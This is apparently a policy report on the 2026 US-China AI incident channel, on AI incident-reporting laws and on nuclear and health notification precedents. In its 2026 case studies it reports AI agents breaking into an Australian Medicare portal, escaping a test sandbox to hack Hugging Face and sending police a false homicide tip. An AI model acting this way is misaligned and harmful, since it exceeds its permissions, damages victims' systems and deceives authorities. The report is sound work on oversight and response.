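The White House released its account, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), late on Friday 25 September. China released its own on Saturday, and Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives the English version. The seventh of its eight items covers both the channel and the AI dialogue. The American wording below is from The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), which quotes the White House fact sheet.

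| | White House, 25 September | China, 26 September |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | The two countries "established" a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | The two sides "agree on the establishment of" an "AI Dialogue" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| Name of the technology | Both countries agreed to use "super intelligence" | "AI" throughout, with nothing about a change of name |

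*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the same Chinese sentences from the State Council, China's cabinet, so the wording has the government's authority as well as the news agency's.

The US side refers to "SI incidents" and the Chinese side to "AI incidents". The difference seems to come from Trump, who prefers "super intelligence" because, he says, "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake, and who wants all US documents to use the new term. If so, the two names mean the same thing. But most people who work on AI use "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than any human, and a serious incident need not involve one. An American official who took the term literally could decide that the channel didn't cover a criminal's misuse of an ordinary model, while a Chinese official would expect to hear about it. After the leaders met again in November, Trump said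 they had discussed superintelligence but had not gone into a definition, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). One line in a shared protocol defining the term would fix this. Without it, two duty officers could spend the first hour of an emergency working out what the term covers.

The dates also differ slightly. "In November" means during that month. "By November" would allow an October meeting, though some readers would take it to mean before November began. Both governments seem to have had November in mind.

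The two sentences about the channel are nearly identical, and in both the governments agree "to establish" it. Neither government claimed in September that the channel existed.

The Chinese text also includes a promise, outside the numbered list, that the two militaries will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention as soon as possible. Military incidents would presumably go through whatever line the memorandum sets up. An accident involving a military AI system could plausibly go through either that line or the AI incident channel, and nobody has said publicly which.

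### What is settled and what is open

Besides the two texts, the main evidence comes from Bessent. He has described the channel as direct and as meant for serious incidents, and wants either side to be able to send prompt warnings about incidents involving its models. Taken together, the public record settles that there will be a channel between these two governments, that AI incidents are its subject, and that both intend to use it for alerts. It leaves open nearly everything that an official on duty would need to know:

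- **Triggers.** Nobody has defined "serious". Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted at the outset that it was unclear which incidents would rise to the level of the channel.
- **Content.** It is equally unclear what each side would tell the other.
- **Staff.** Neither government has named the agency that will send or receive messages. This was still true on 17 November, when EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reviewed the public statements.
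- **Hours.** The texts contain no promise of staffing at night or at weekends.
- **Reply times.** They set no deadline for answering, or even for confirming receipt.
- **Follow-up.** No public document covers what happens after an alert: whether the recipient must investigate, share findings or act.

Operating hours may be the easiest of these gaps to overlook. In winter Beijing is thirteen hours ahead of Washington, so nine-to-five working days in the two capitals do not overlap. If an American official sends a warning at 10 a.m. on a Friday, it arrives in Beijing at 11 p.m. If the Chinese end keeps office hours, nobody reads it until 9 a.m. on Monday, 58 hours later.

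Without agreed triggers, warnings would be slower because each government would have to decide case by case whether an incident was serious enough to warn its main rival. A first list of triggers might not be hard to agree on. Cai Cuihong, who helps run an AI governance centre at Fudan University in Shanghai, proposes that the two countries work on cyberattacks, AI-enabled fraud, loss of control in autonomous systems and the protection of critical infrastructure. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua suggests assessing cross-border risks such as loss of control over AI agents, misuse by terrorists and deepfakes. In May, Bessent said the aim was to stop powerful models from spreading to non-state groups. Loss of control and dangerous misuse by such groups would be a reasonable start, and both are close to the conditions that Gomez and colleagues say should trigger immediate escalation. Fraud and deepfakes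 are so common that including them would make urgent warnings easy to miss.

Bessent's phrase about each side warning of incidents involving "its models" would also need revising. Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their best models, which anyone can download and alter. If criminals in Ohio adapted such a model to attack American hospitals, it would in some sense be a Chinese model, but the American government would see the harm first and the Chinese developer might never hear of it. A better rule would require whichever government first learns of an incident to send the warning, regardless of where the model came from.

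Until the two sides fill these gaps, an American official with an urgent warning would have to use existing routes. The most promising is probably the one that produced the agreement, since Bessent's and He Lifeng's staffs are already in regular contact. But those staffs work on tariffs and might not know what to do with a technical report about a runaway AI agent.

### What happened in November

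On 10 November Bessent spoke in New York to the National Committee on US-China Relations. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes him saying that the leaders' coming meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue and help to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement "firmly in command". He said they had agreed to establish the alert channel, which suggests it was not yet running.

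Trump and Xi met on 19 November, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. The meeting lasted about an hour, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026), and covered tariffs, farm exports, Iran and Taiwan as well as AI. In the Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called on both countries to strengthen communication and coordination against AI's safety risks and to keep AI always under human control. The two sides also agreed to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole. The account does not mention the incident channel or a session of the AI dialogue.

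BigGo Finance also reported that the leaders had agreed to set up "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. The phrase was undefined and does not appear in the Chinese account, so it is weak evidence of a new commitment. On the same day, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026), Trump told the APEC leaders' meeting that the United States opposed global regulation of AI. That position is compatible with the reported agreement, because a president can reject worldwide rules and still accept a few understandings with one rival.

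The Chinese text seemed to promise a separate meeting of the dialogue in November, but there is no public report of one. The Korea Times had suggested in September that the promised "exchange" was simply the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen, and Bessent's speech fits that reading. On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, China's commerce ministry announced that the new Board of Trade had held its first meeting by video on 13 November and that a working group on agriculture would meet soon. Governments that publicised a video meeting on trade would probably have publicised an AI session as well. An unannounced session is still possible, because technical officials sometimes meet without publicity.

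The Board of Trade also gives a rough idea of how long the channel might take to open. Trump and Xi chartered the board in May and put it into operation in September, and it first met in November, six months after it was chartered. At the same pace, a channel agreed in late September would open around the end of March 2027. It could open sooner, since it needs only a contact point at each end, or later, since AI is a more sensitive subject than trade. George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group, whom Ng interviewed, expected the two governments to start with easier topics such as farm trade to build trust.

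The next opportunity is the Group of 20 summit at Trump's golf club in Miami in December, where the two leaders expect to meet again. Neither Ng nor ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) lists any plans for AI there. Announcing one agency on each side, with a phone number that someone answers at night, would improve response time more than another statement of principle and would cost little.

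### What each side wants from it

In May, Bessent, the channel's main American sponsor, described its purpose as keeping powerful models out of the hands of non-state groups. By November he was talking mainly about shared risks and misunderstandings between the two governments. The November purpose suits the agreement better, because neither government has promised to act on a warning, and a message alone can clear up a misunderstanding but cannot stop a model from spreading.

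Trump puts more faith in his own relationship with Xi. Ng reported that he told Xi in Shenzhen there would never be trouble while the two of them ran their countries. In September he had said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership in AI. Wang Zichen, of the Center for China and Globalization, a think tank in Beijing, welcomed the September outcomes. He told the Associated Press that personal diplomacy mattered but that the emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis mechanisms looked like an effort to make stability more durable. Wang has the better argument for emergencies, because a leader may be asleep or on an aircraft when one happens, and leaders leave office.

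Xi has pressed publicly for coordination at both autumn meetings. Before the May summit, China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, called for a "race to the top" on safety and said the two countries should check the brakes before setting off. Chinese scholars, whose views are not official policy, have been more specific. Xiao thinks a sweeping framework is unrealistic and wants narrow projects on clearly shared risks, including exchanges on how to evaluate models, rehearsals of AI emergencies, and ways to communicate about incidents. She wants these partly because a malfunctioning AI system could look like a deliberate attack.

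Cai also favours incident reporting, but only if both sides share on equal terms, because China would not accept frameworks "defined unilaterally by the US". This matters for the missing triggers, since Beijing might reject a definition of a serious incident written by American officials alone, even if it agreed with most of the content. She also worries that "AI security" could become a pretext for restricting civilian AI, open-source models or the movement of researchers. Her other demand, that AI governance should not become a closed club and should include developing countries, is harder to meet through a channel between two governments. CICIR's essay argues instead that only China and the United States have the means to lead the rest of the world towards a workable framework. A two-country channel that later shared its warnings more widely might satisfy both Cai and CICIR.

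Doubts about the agreement come mostly from the rivalry between the two countries. Washington tightened its restrictions on advanced AI chips just before the Shenzhen meeting. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) lists the new curbs, the unfinished tariff deal and political change in Washington among the threats to the thaw. Brookings recommended in July that the AI talks leave out export controls, open-source policy and Chinese access to American models. So far the two governments have kept chips separate, at least to the extent that the dispute did not stop Xi from calling for cooperation on AI risks. Brookings also recommended that each delegation pair senior officials with technical experts. Bessent, He and Greer are senior enough, but all three were there chiefly to negotiate trade.

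If the AI dialogue remains part of the trade consultations, a breakdown in the trade talks could end it too, much as China suspended climate and military talks over Pelosi's visit to Taiwan. The trade truce now runs until 10 January 2027. On the other hand, the consultations had reached their eighth round by September, and both leaders care about the results, so they have reasons to keep the officials talking. The safest course would be for the trade officials to finish negotiating the channel and then hand it to an agency that is staffed overnight and has no role in tariff negotiations.

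## Companies' duties to report AI incidents to governments

A government can use a hotline only after it learns of an incident. If the incident starts inside an AI company, the government may not learn of it until the company reports it. Outsiders sometimes notice first, but a government that relies on them cannot know when it will hear. Requiring companies to notify the government limits this delay.

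### The deadlines in December 2026

Several jurisdictions have adopted such duties, with deadlines that range from one hour to fifteen days.

| Rule | What companies must report | To whom | How soon | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incidents involving high-risk AI systems | The authority in the country where the incident happened | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Starts 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, 2 August 2028 for systems inside regulated products |
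| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the code of practice | Serious incidents involving the most capable general-purpose models | The EU's AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate | Act: "without undue delay". Code: 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | In force; the code is voluntary |
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | The state's Office of Emergency Services; in imminent danger, any suitable authority, such as the police | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force since 1 January 2026 |
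| New York, RAISE Act | Safety incidents | State authorities | 72 hours | Starts 1 January 2027 |
| US federal law | No duty specific to AI | – | – | Voluntary framework only |
| China, cybersecurity incident reporting measures | Cybersecurity incidents above a set severity | The provincial cyberspace authority; for critical infrastructure, the police and the sector's regulator | 4 hours; 1 hour for critical infrastructure | In force since 1 November 2025 |
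| Australia | No duty yet | – | – | Legislation planned for 2027 |

Every one of these clocks starts when the company finds out about the incident, which may be long after the incident begins.

Article 73 of the EU AI Act is probably the best known of the rules, but it does not apply yet. It covers "high-risk" AI, such as systems for hiring, border control or medical devices. The law firm Pinsent Masons lists incident reporting among the high-risk rules that EU lawmakers planned to postpone. The regulation that postponed them took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the rules were due to start, and Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* sets out the new dates. According to Forkast, only nine of the 27 member states had fully designated their supervising authorities by June, so companies in much of the EU might not have known where to report an incident.

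The same regulation simplifies reporting for some companies. If a company builds an AI system on its own general-purpose model, the AI Office becomes the system's only supervisor and receives the serious incident reports, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The company should then need to file only one report for an incident in five countries.

The frontier models in most emergency scenarios fall under Article 55, which the postponement did not change. Its wording is vague, but companies can follow the code of practice to show that they comply. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026) compares the code with Chinese and American rules and notes that, under the code, reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. A company may also send an incomplete first report and add to it later. This helps in an emergency, because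 a rough warning on the second day is more useful to other countries than a careful account in the third week.

California's law is narrower than its deadlines suggest. The text that the California Legislature passed in 2025 defines four kinds of critical safety incident:

- somebody steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights, and death or injury results;
- a catastrophic risk comes to pass and causes harm (roughly, more than 50 people killed or badly hurt, or over $1 billion in damage);
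- a developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that clearly raises catastrophic risk.

A press release from the sponsor of California's SB 53 had given major cyberattacks and loss of control as examples of reportable incidents, but did not mention injury. A California State Assembly analysis records that amendments limited certain categories to incidents that "actually result in harm" and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. New York and Illinois have followed California, and New York's law has a shorter reporting deadline, according to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice.

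The US federal government has no equivalent. *Message Incoming* (Croxton, Robusto and colleagues, 2024) proposed that Congress create a voluntary federal reporting hub, modelled partly on the confidential system for reporting aviation hazards, at an estimated cost of $10–25 million a year. In June 2026 the Trump administration instead issued an executive order and a memorandum that, according to Xiao, emphasise testing frontier models and close cooperation with companies. By October companies were starting to adopt a self-regulatory safety framework from the president, according to *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* (Duball).

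The federal government will run the American end of the incident channel with Beijing, but American reporting laws direct companies to report to state offices. California's emergency office may pass a report to the federal government, but the law does not require it to.

China has the shortest reporting deadlines, but they apply to cybersecurity incidents in general and mostly fall on whoever operates the damaged network. If a foreign company's AI agent broke into a Chinese hospital's network, the hospital would have to report it. In September 2025, a national standards committee issued advisory emergency guidelines for generative AI. They sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, which should help officials recognise a serious one. The National Emergency Response Plan calls for officials to carry out "mass monitoring and prevention" of AI security incidents but sets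 no reporting deadline for developers. Zhang and colleagues conclude that Chinese rules still deal mainly with harmful content and ordinary security problems, and much less with catastrophes.

### What happened in 2026

In the summer of 2026, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic caused three well-publicised incidents. These are the best available evidence on how quickly companies notice and disclose what their systems have done. None was an AI emergency, since the harm was small and one country could handle it.

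| Incident | When the company noticed | When the authorities learned | Did a deadline apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agent breaches an Australian Medicare portal, 19 June | Within 54 days | After 83 days | No |
| Claude sends Philadelphia police a false tip, 18 July | After more than two months | After 81 days | No |
| OpenAI agent breaks into Hugging Face, July | After about a week | Before OpenAI noticed | Not in California; arguable under the EU code |

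The Medicare case has the best records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament. OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. The agent failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, turned to a statistics portal belonging to another, Services Australia, and broke in. The rest of the timeline is in Canberra time:

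- 12 August: By this date OpenAI's security team has documented the breach, after a review covering billions of agent runs.
- 10 September, 2:42 a.m.: OpenAI emails Services Australia, at an address meant for security tips from the public.
- 11 September, 2:12 p.m.: Staff find the email in their daily sweep of the inbox.
- 14 September: After a weekend, they start checking whether the flaw is real.
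- 15 September: They confirm it.
- 19 September: By about this date the prime minister's office and the National Cyber Security Coordinator know.

OpenAI took up to 54 days to notice the breach and at least 29 more to send an email, and the Australian government then took nine days to pass the news to its leaders. A reporting law could have shortened only the second and third periods. If OpenAI discovered the breach on 12 August, the 15-day rule in California's SB 53 would have brought the email forward by two weeks, and New York's 72-hour rule by 26 days. Neither rule applied. Australia had no reporting rule, and the breach also fell outside SB 53 because nobody had been hurt.

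The recipient caused the last nine days of the delay. OpenAI's email described a "security vulnerability", so staff spent their first working day checking whether the flaw existed, when an outside agent had already used it. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the national cyber centre heard on 15 September, five days after the email. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained about the delay and the use of a general mailbox. His complaint about the mailbox was reasonable, but a company can only write to a better address if the government publishes one.

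A Claude model submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder through a Philadelphia police website, according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip*, dates the tip to 18 July and says that Anthropic took over two months to discover it. Anthropic told the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026), which was at most 19 days after the discovery. The tip does not seem to have diverted any detectives. Most of the delay was in detection, and no deadline applied, because a false tip that injures nobody is far below the reporting threshold in any of the American laws.

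The case of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for download, went differently because the victim noticed the attack. During a test, an OpenAI agent escaped from its sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep it off the internet, and compromised some of Hugging Face's infrastructure. OpenAI disclosed this on 21 July, according to Sparke Helmore's *Autonomous AI and unauthorised access*. People familiar with the investigation told Reuters, in a story iTnews ran as *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, that the hacking went on for days and that OpenAI noticed only well after the threat was over and the FBI already knew about it. Xiao adds that an open-source model from the Chinese company Z.ai helped to contain the agent.

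California decided that the hack did not meet SB 53's threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). The law also did not cover break-ins by Anthropic and Meta systems that were disclosed later, according to Mission Local, which published Pho's article. Nor did it cover an incident in May in which OpenAI agents hijacked a German website. The public learned of that incident from Reuters in September.

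California's attorney general treated the Hugging Face hack as more serious than the state's reporting law did. He opened an investigation in September, had served a subpoena by early October, and sued OpenAI in November, alleging that a lack of safeguards led to the hack (LAist, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*, 2026). In August, OpenAI had asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it once opposed (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026). In November, Ziosi's list of the state's unfinished tasks still included getting enough information about serious incidents to the government.

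### Why the deadlines missed these cases

**Models that only the company uses.** The agent in the Medicare case was internal, and the agent in the Hugging Face case was in testing. The EU AI Act excludes research, testing and development on models that have not yet reached the market. The code's five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches otherwise fits the Hugging Face hack fairly well, so a lawyer could argue either way about whether it applied. California does cover internal models. Its definition of a critical safety incident does not depend on whether the public can use the model. Large developers must also regularly send the emergency office their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, as the law firm O'Melveny explains. The public does not see those assessments, and they describe what a company thinks could go wrong, so they would not alert anybody to an escape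 in progress.

This gap matters more for emergencies than for everyday harm. A company's strongest models are usually internal, because it tests models before selling them, and a scenario in which an unreleased model copies itself to rented servers would fall within the gap.

Suppose thieves copy a frontier model's weights on Monday and the company finds out on Tuesday. Under SB 53, the company would have no deadline to report the theft unless it led to death or injury. Gomez and Machado would escalate it at once. The EU code is closer to their view because it requires companies to report stolen weights within five days, but that is still slow when the thieves can start running the model the same evening.

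California's narrower rule spares its emergency office many minor reports. But a government can also sort reports by severity, as the Chinese guidelines do, and reserve the 24-hour deadline for the few conditions that Gomez and colleagues would escalate immediately.

Reporting laws usually protect the people of the place that passed them. Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires companies to report to the EU country where the incident happened, and California's SB 53 requires them to report to the state. OpenAI had no duty to report the breach to Australia, and even if the breach had been reportable in California, no rule would have required California to tell the Australian government. Governments can take on a separate duty to warn each other, or each country can require foreign companies to report to it directly.

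After the OpenAI Medicare breach, the Australian government ordered a rapid review and in November accepted all 18 of its recommendations. The third is that officials consider "mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", and the fourth covers near misses, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). The government also plans an AI regulator that can impose large penalties. The headline of The Express Tribune's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026) is accurate about the plan, but the recommendations create no duty and set no start date, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026).

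A company that reports directly to the victim's government can warn it without an intermediary. Direct reporting becomes cumbersome if an AI agent has entered systems in thirty countries, each with its own form, deadline and definition of a "serious" incident. A company in that position might reasonably spend the first night on containment and file most of the reports the next morning.

The largest gap is that companies can fail to notice incidents, and a tighter deadline would not close it. Because the deadline runs from discovery, a company that monitors its agents poorly has fewer incidents to report and can legally go months without reporting one. Services Australia had not spotted the intruder either. Ax Sharma, a security researcher, told Coker that if one of the best-resourced laboratories could not see its own agent probing somebody else's system in real time, other organisations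 should assume that they can't.

Lawmakers could require monitoring as well as reporting. China's guidelines recommend automated, real-time monitoring of a model's inputs and outputs. A binding version could set the reporting deadline based on when a competent developer should have noticed the incident. Regulators would then have to decide what a competent developer would have seen, probably using logs that the developer controls. That is difficult, but courts and accident investigators answer similar questions about other industries.

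### Sharing without a duty

The Frontier Model Forum gives its member companies a voluntary way to share safety information. According to its slides for the May 2026 workshop at NIST, members share information about flaws in models, such as tricks that defeat safeguards; threats, such as signs that attackers are trying to reach a model; and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. A company that hears about a new trick can search its own logs for it, so the exchange may well speed up detection.

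The Forum's information sharing does not speed up reporting to governments. The Forum states that it plays no part in mandatory incident reporting, and it warns against designing sharing schemes that accidentally trigger legal reporting duties, presumably because companies would then share less. Its categories also fit the 2026 cases poorly, because they cover attacks on models and what models are able to do. It is not obvious where a member would report that its own agent had broken into someone else's computer.

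The Forum also objects to deadlines that leave no time for thorough analysis. A two-stage report answers most of this objection, since the company can send the bare facts first and its analysis later. The Medicare email does not support this objection, because it was five paragraphs long and OpenAI sent it at least 29 days after documenting the breach. The review of billions of runs may explain some of the delay, but OpenAI could have sent a first notice before the review finished.

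A stronger reason for companies to hesitate is that a report can be used against them. Croxton and colleagues wanted to house their hub at NIST partly because NIST is not an enforcement agency. The fourth recommendation of Australia's review suggests protections like the country's existing "Limited Use" rules, which restrict how agencies may use information that a company gives them about a cyber incident. The review also asks officials to consider making it a crime to fail to prevent harm by an AI model. The two proposals are compatible if the protection covers only what a company reports on time. Under a 72-hour rule, OpenAI would have had to report by 15 August to be protected, and it wrote to the Australian government after that date.

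## Notification from one government to another

No AI agreement now in force obliges one government to warn another. When an OpenAI agent broke into Australia's Medicare portal, the company sent the warning itself, to a general mailbox, and no rule obliged the US government to pass on anything it knew. The closest thing to such a rule is Article 73 of the EU's AI Act, which from December 2027 will require national authorities to notify the European Commission immediately of serious incidents. Governments have accepted a duty to warn one another of nuclear accidents since 1986 and, in its present form, of disease outbreaks since 2005, in both cases after a government had kept quiet about one.

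### Chernobyl and the nuclear convention

Reactor 4 at Chernobyl exploded at 1:23 a.m. Moscow time on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet government told no other country. On the morning of 28 April, radioactive particles on a worker's shoes set off an alarm at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden, about 1,100 kilometres away. The Swedes first suspected their own plant, then worked out that the wind had carried the particles from the Soviet Union. Swedish diplomats asked Soviet officials whether there had been an accident, and the officials denied it. Soviet television broadcast a statement of a few sentences at 9 p.m. that day, nearly 68 hours after the explosion.

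A duty to notify could not have prevented the whole delay, because officials in Moscow needed time to grasp how bad the accident was. But they knew it was serious by about 2 p.m. on 27 April, when they began evacuating the nearby town of Pripyat, and they waited another 31 hours before admitting anything abroad.

Governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident on 26 September 1986, five months after the Chernobyl explosion, and it took effect a month later. China, Russia and the United States are all parties. It covers any nuclear reactor under a state's jurisdiction or control, including military ones, and other facilities and activities, such as fuel plants and waste stores. A state must notify others when an accident releases radioactive material, or is likely to, and the release has crossed or may cross a border in a way that could matter for another country's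 safety. Because of the words "likely" and "may", a government can't wait for proof of harm abroad. States don't have to report accidents with nuclear weapons, but may do so voluntarily.

The state must notify the International Atomic Energy Agency and any country that may be affected "forthwith". The convention sets no limit in hours. The first message gives the nature of the accident, its time and, where appropriate, its exact location. The state then has to supply whatever it has of the following, and keep updating it:

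- the facility involved;
- the assumed or established cause, and how the accident is likely to develop;
- the amount, composition and height of the release;
- the weather and water conditions that will carry it;
- the results of monitoring;
- the protective measures taken or planned.

Each state also names a contact point that is available at all hours, and the agency keeps the list.

Most of this would carry over to AI easily. The phrase "assumed cause" would be useful while investigators are still reading logs, and the equivalent of the weather forecast would be a list of the cloud companies and networks that an escaped model could reach next. "Jurisdiction or control" would be harder to apply, because a reactor stands in one country, while an AI emergency may involve several, each of which could reasonably expect another to give the notification. An AI version would have to bind both the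 developer's government and the government of the country where the machines are.

Radiation monitoring also supports the nuclear convention, whereas nobody has an instrument that detects a stolen AI model running in a foreign data centre. Radiation crosses borders and other countries have detectors, so a government that stays silent will probably be found out, as the Soviet Union was within three days of the Chernobyl accident. Even detection does not always produce a notification. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe picked up ruthenium-106, a radioactive isotope, and French researchers traced it to an area between the Volga and the Urals. Russian officials denied that any of their plants had released it. Russia could also have argued that it owed no warning, because the amounts that reached other countries were too small to harm anyone.

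### Disease outbreaks

The International Health Regulations bind 196 states. Governments rewrote them in 2005 after SARS, which had circulated in southern China for about three months before Beijing reported it to the World Health Organization (WHO). Unlike the nuclear convention, they have clocks. National officials must assess any report of an urgent event within 48 hours, using four questions:

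1. Is the impact on public health serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk that it will spread internationally?
4. Is there a significant risk of restrictions on travel or trade?

If the answer to any two of the questions is yes, the state must notify the WHO within 24 hours of finishing the assessment. The notification must therefore come within 72 hours of the first national report. States must always notify the WHO of smallpox, polio caused by wild virus, SARS, and human influenza of a new subtype, whatever the answers to the questions. The WHO may also act on rumours and press reports. If it asks a government to verify one, the government must send a first reply within 24 hours.

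On 27 December 2019 a hospital doctor in Wuhan reported several suspicious pneumonia cases to local health officials. Even if national officials had taken the longest time the International Health Regulations allow to receive and assess that report, China would have had to notify the WHO by 30 December. According to the WHO's timeline, its China office instead found a public notice about the cases on the Wuhan health commission's website on 31 December. The WHO asked for information on 1 January and Chinese officials supplied it on 3 January, which was later than the regulations allow.

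On the strictest reading, the first official notice came about four days late, and the details took much longer. Chinese laboratories had sequenced the virus by the first days of January, but the genome was not public until a team in Shanghai released it on 11 January. Chinese officials did not confirm until 20 January that the virus was passing between people, which was the fact other governments most needed. The regulations require states to keep sending timely and detailed information after the first notice, but they set no deadline in hours for it. An AI agreement that set a deadline only for the first notice could fail in the same way.

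Governments can also regret notifying others promptly. South African scientists spotted a heavily mutated variant of the same virus in November 2021, and their government reported it to the WHO on 24 November. Within days, many countries had banned flights from southern Africa. South Africa's government complained that it was being punished for good science. The complaint had some merit, since the variant was already circulating elsewhere.

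### A 48-hour rule for AI institutes

The most specific proposal to bring this kind of duty to AI came after a scandal over Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI. From December 2025, users generated thousands of sexualised images an hour with it, showing real people, including children. Just Security's *Grok Showed the World What Ungoverned AI Looks Like* describes how governments responded separately. Malaysia and Indonesia banned Grok, French investigators raided the Paris offices of X, the social network where it runs, and Brazil's chief prosecutor gave X five days to stop the images. The company then blocked them only where they were illegal.

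The essay recommends a standing Rapid Response Network made up of the government institutes that test advanced AI models in the United Kingdom, the United States, the EU, Japan, Singapore, India and Canada, with China joining too. If an AI system caused harm in more than one country, members would have to share their data on the incident within 24 to 48 hours. Separately, the large economies would sign notification agreements requiring a government that receives a warning to do whatever its own laws allow, with a minimum response that every signatory could manage. None of this needs a new treaty body, and the essay expects that such agreements could take effect within months.

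Grok is an odd basis for this proposal, because the images were public and the major governments reacted within days without needing to be notified. They lacked a way to act together, which a data exchange would not have provided. The promised minimum response would help more, because governments could decide what to do faster, but it is also the part they will find hardest to sign. A rule triggered by cross-border harm would also cover a great many minor cases, since popular AI products have users nearly everywhere, and it would miss a stolen model that has not yet harmed anyone. The nuclear convention avoids the second problem by including accidents that "may" have cross-border effects.

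If governments exchange data about AI incidents, they will want it in a common format. In February 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, published a reporting framework with 29 criteria, seven of them mandatory. They include what happened, the type and severity of harm, and the kind of AI system involved. The framework lets officials in different countries compare cases, and they can leave voluntary criteria blank when information is missing. But it doesn't specify who should receive a report or by when, and most of its criteria suit a report written after the incident. The nuclear convention's short first message is a better model for an urgent warning.

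### Eight gates and ten incidents

Governments that share a common notification form must still decide when to send it. For AI, the escalation framework that Gomez and colleagues tested in spring 2026 is the most developed guide to that decision. Its immediate triggers are openly modelled on the health regulations' list of diseases that always require notification. Its rule for grouping small incidents comes from DORA, the EU's law on computer failures in finance.

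The eight criteria form a flowchart with three possible results. "Escalate" means governments need to coordinate, "alert" means they should share information or help, and "discard" means no international response. The Grok case was one of the ten incidents in the test. Gomez and colleagues report the results for Grok at gates 3, 4 and 5b, and the other answers below come from applying the criteria to the public facts.

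| Gate | Question | Grok images |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Was AI a cause? | Yes, Grok made the images |
| 2 | Does an exclusion apply, such as military use? | No |
| 3 | Did AI help with mass-casualty weapons, did weights leak, or did the developer lose control? | No, so no immediate escalation |
| 4 | Does the incident share a root cause with other recent ones? | Yes, so assess all the images together |
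| 5a | Is the harm of a recognised type? | Yes |
| 5b | Is it severe or catastrophic (level 4 or 5 of 5)? | Reported as yes |
| 6 | Does containing it take more than one country? | Yes |
| 7 | Is there permanent harm with effects in other countries? | Probably, since people keep and repost copies |
| 8 | Was it a near miss that exposes a wider weakness? | Not applicable, because the harm happened |

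Gate 4 matters most here because the framework treats the images as one event. A single image might score 2 or 3 for severity, and the assessment would end there. But at its peak Grok was producing about 6,700 images an hour, a rate of some 320,000 in 48 hours. Anyone with the image count could have reached gate 5b on the first day, though the company, which had the count, also had the least reason to share it.

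The answer at gate 5b is less certain than it appears in the table. Gomez and colleagues put the combined severity at 4 to 5 in one passage. In another, they report that the case never scored above 3 in any category when measured against the scale's written descriptions, because the scale does not cover distress or loss of dignity well. The case scored 3 in several categories, and the framework has no way to add those scores up. With a 3, it would have had to escalate at gate 7, on the basis of permanent harm, as the Russian influence operations did. Two duty officers using the same flowchart could therefore reach different results, a disagreement the framework is partly meant to prevent.

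The framework worked well for sudden, severe events with a clear AI cause, such as the espionage campaign that used Anthropic's coding tool. It worked worst for ongoing harm with no clear start. OpenAI disclosed that roughly 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, about 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. Testing the framework on this case gave the result "escalate", but the result would be the same every week because the harm is always present in many countries. Gomez and colleagues conclude that such a trigger would fire either constantly or never. They prefer to set a baseline and raise the alarm when the rate jumps, as banks do with fraud. That requires agreed categories and continuous data from several companies, and neither exists yet. This problem matters less for emergencies, which are usually sudden changes.

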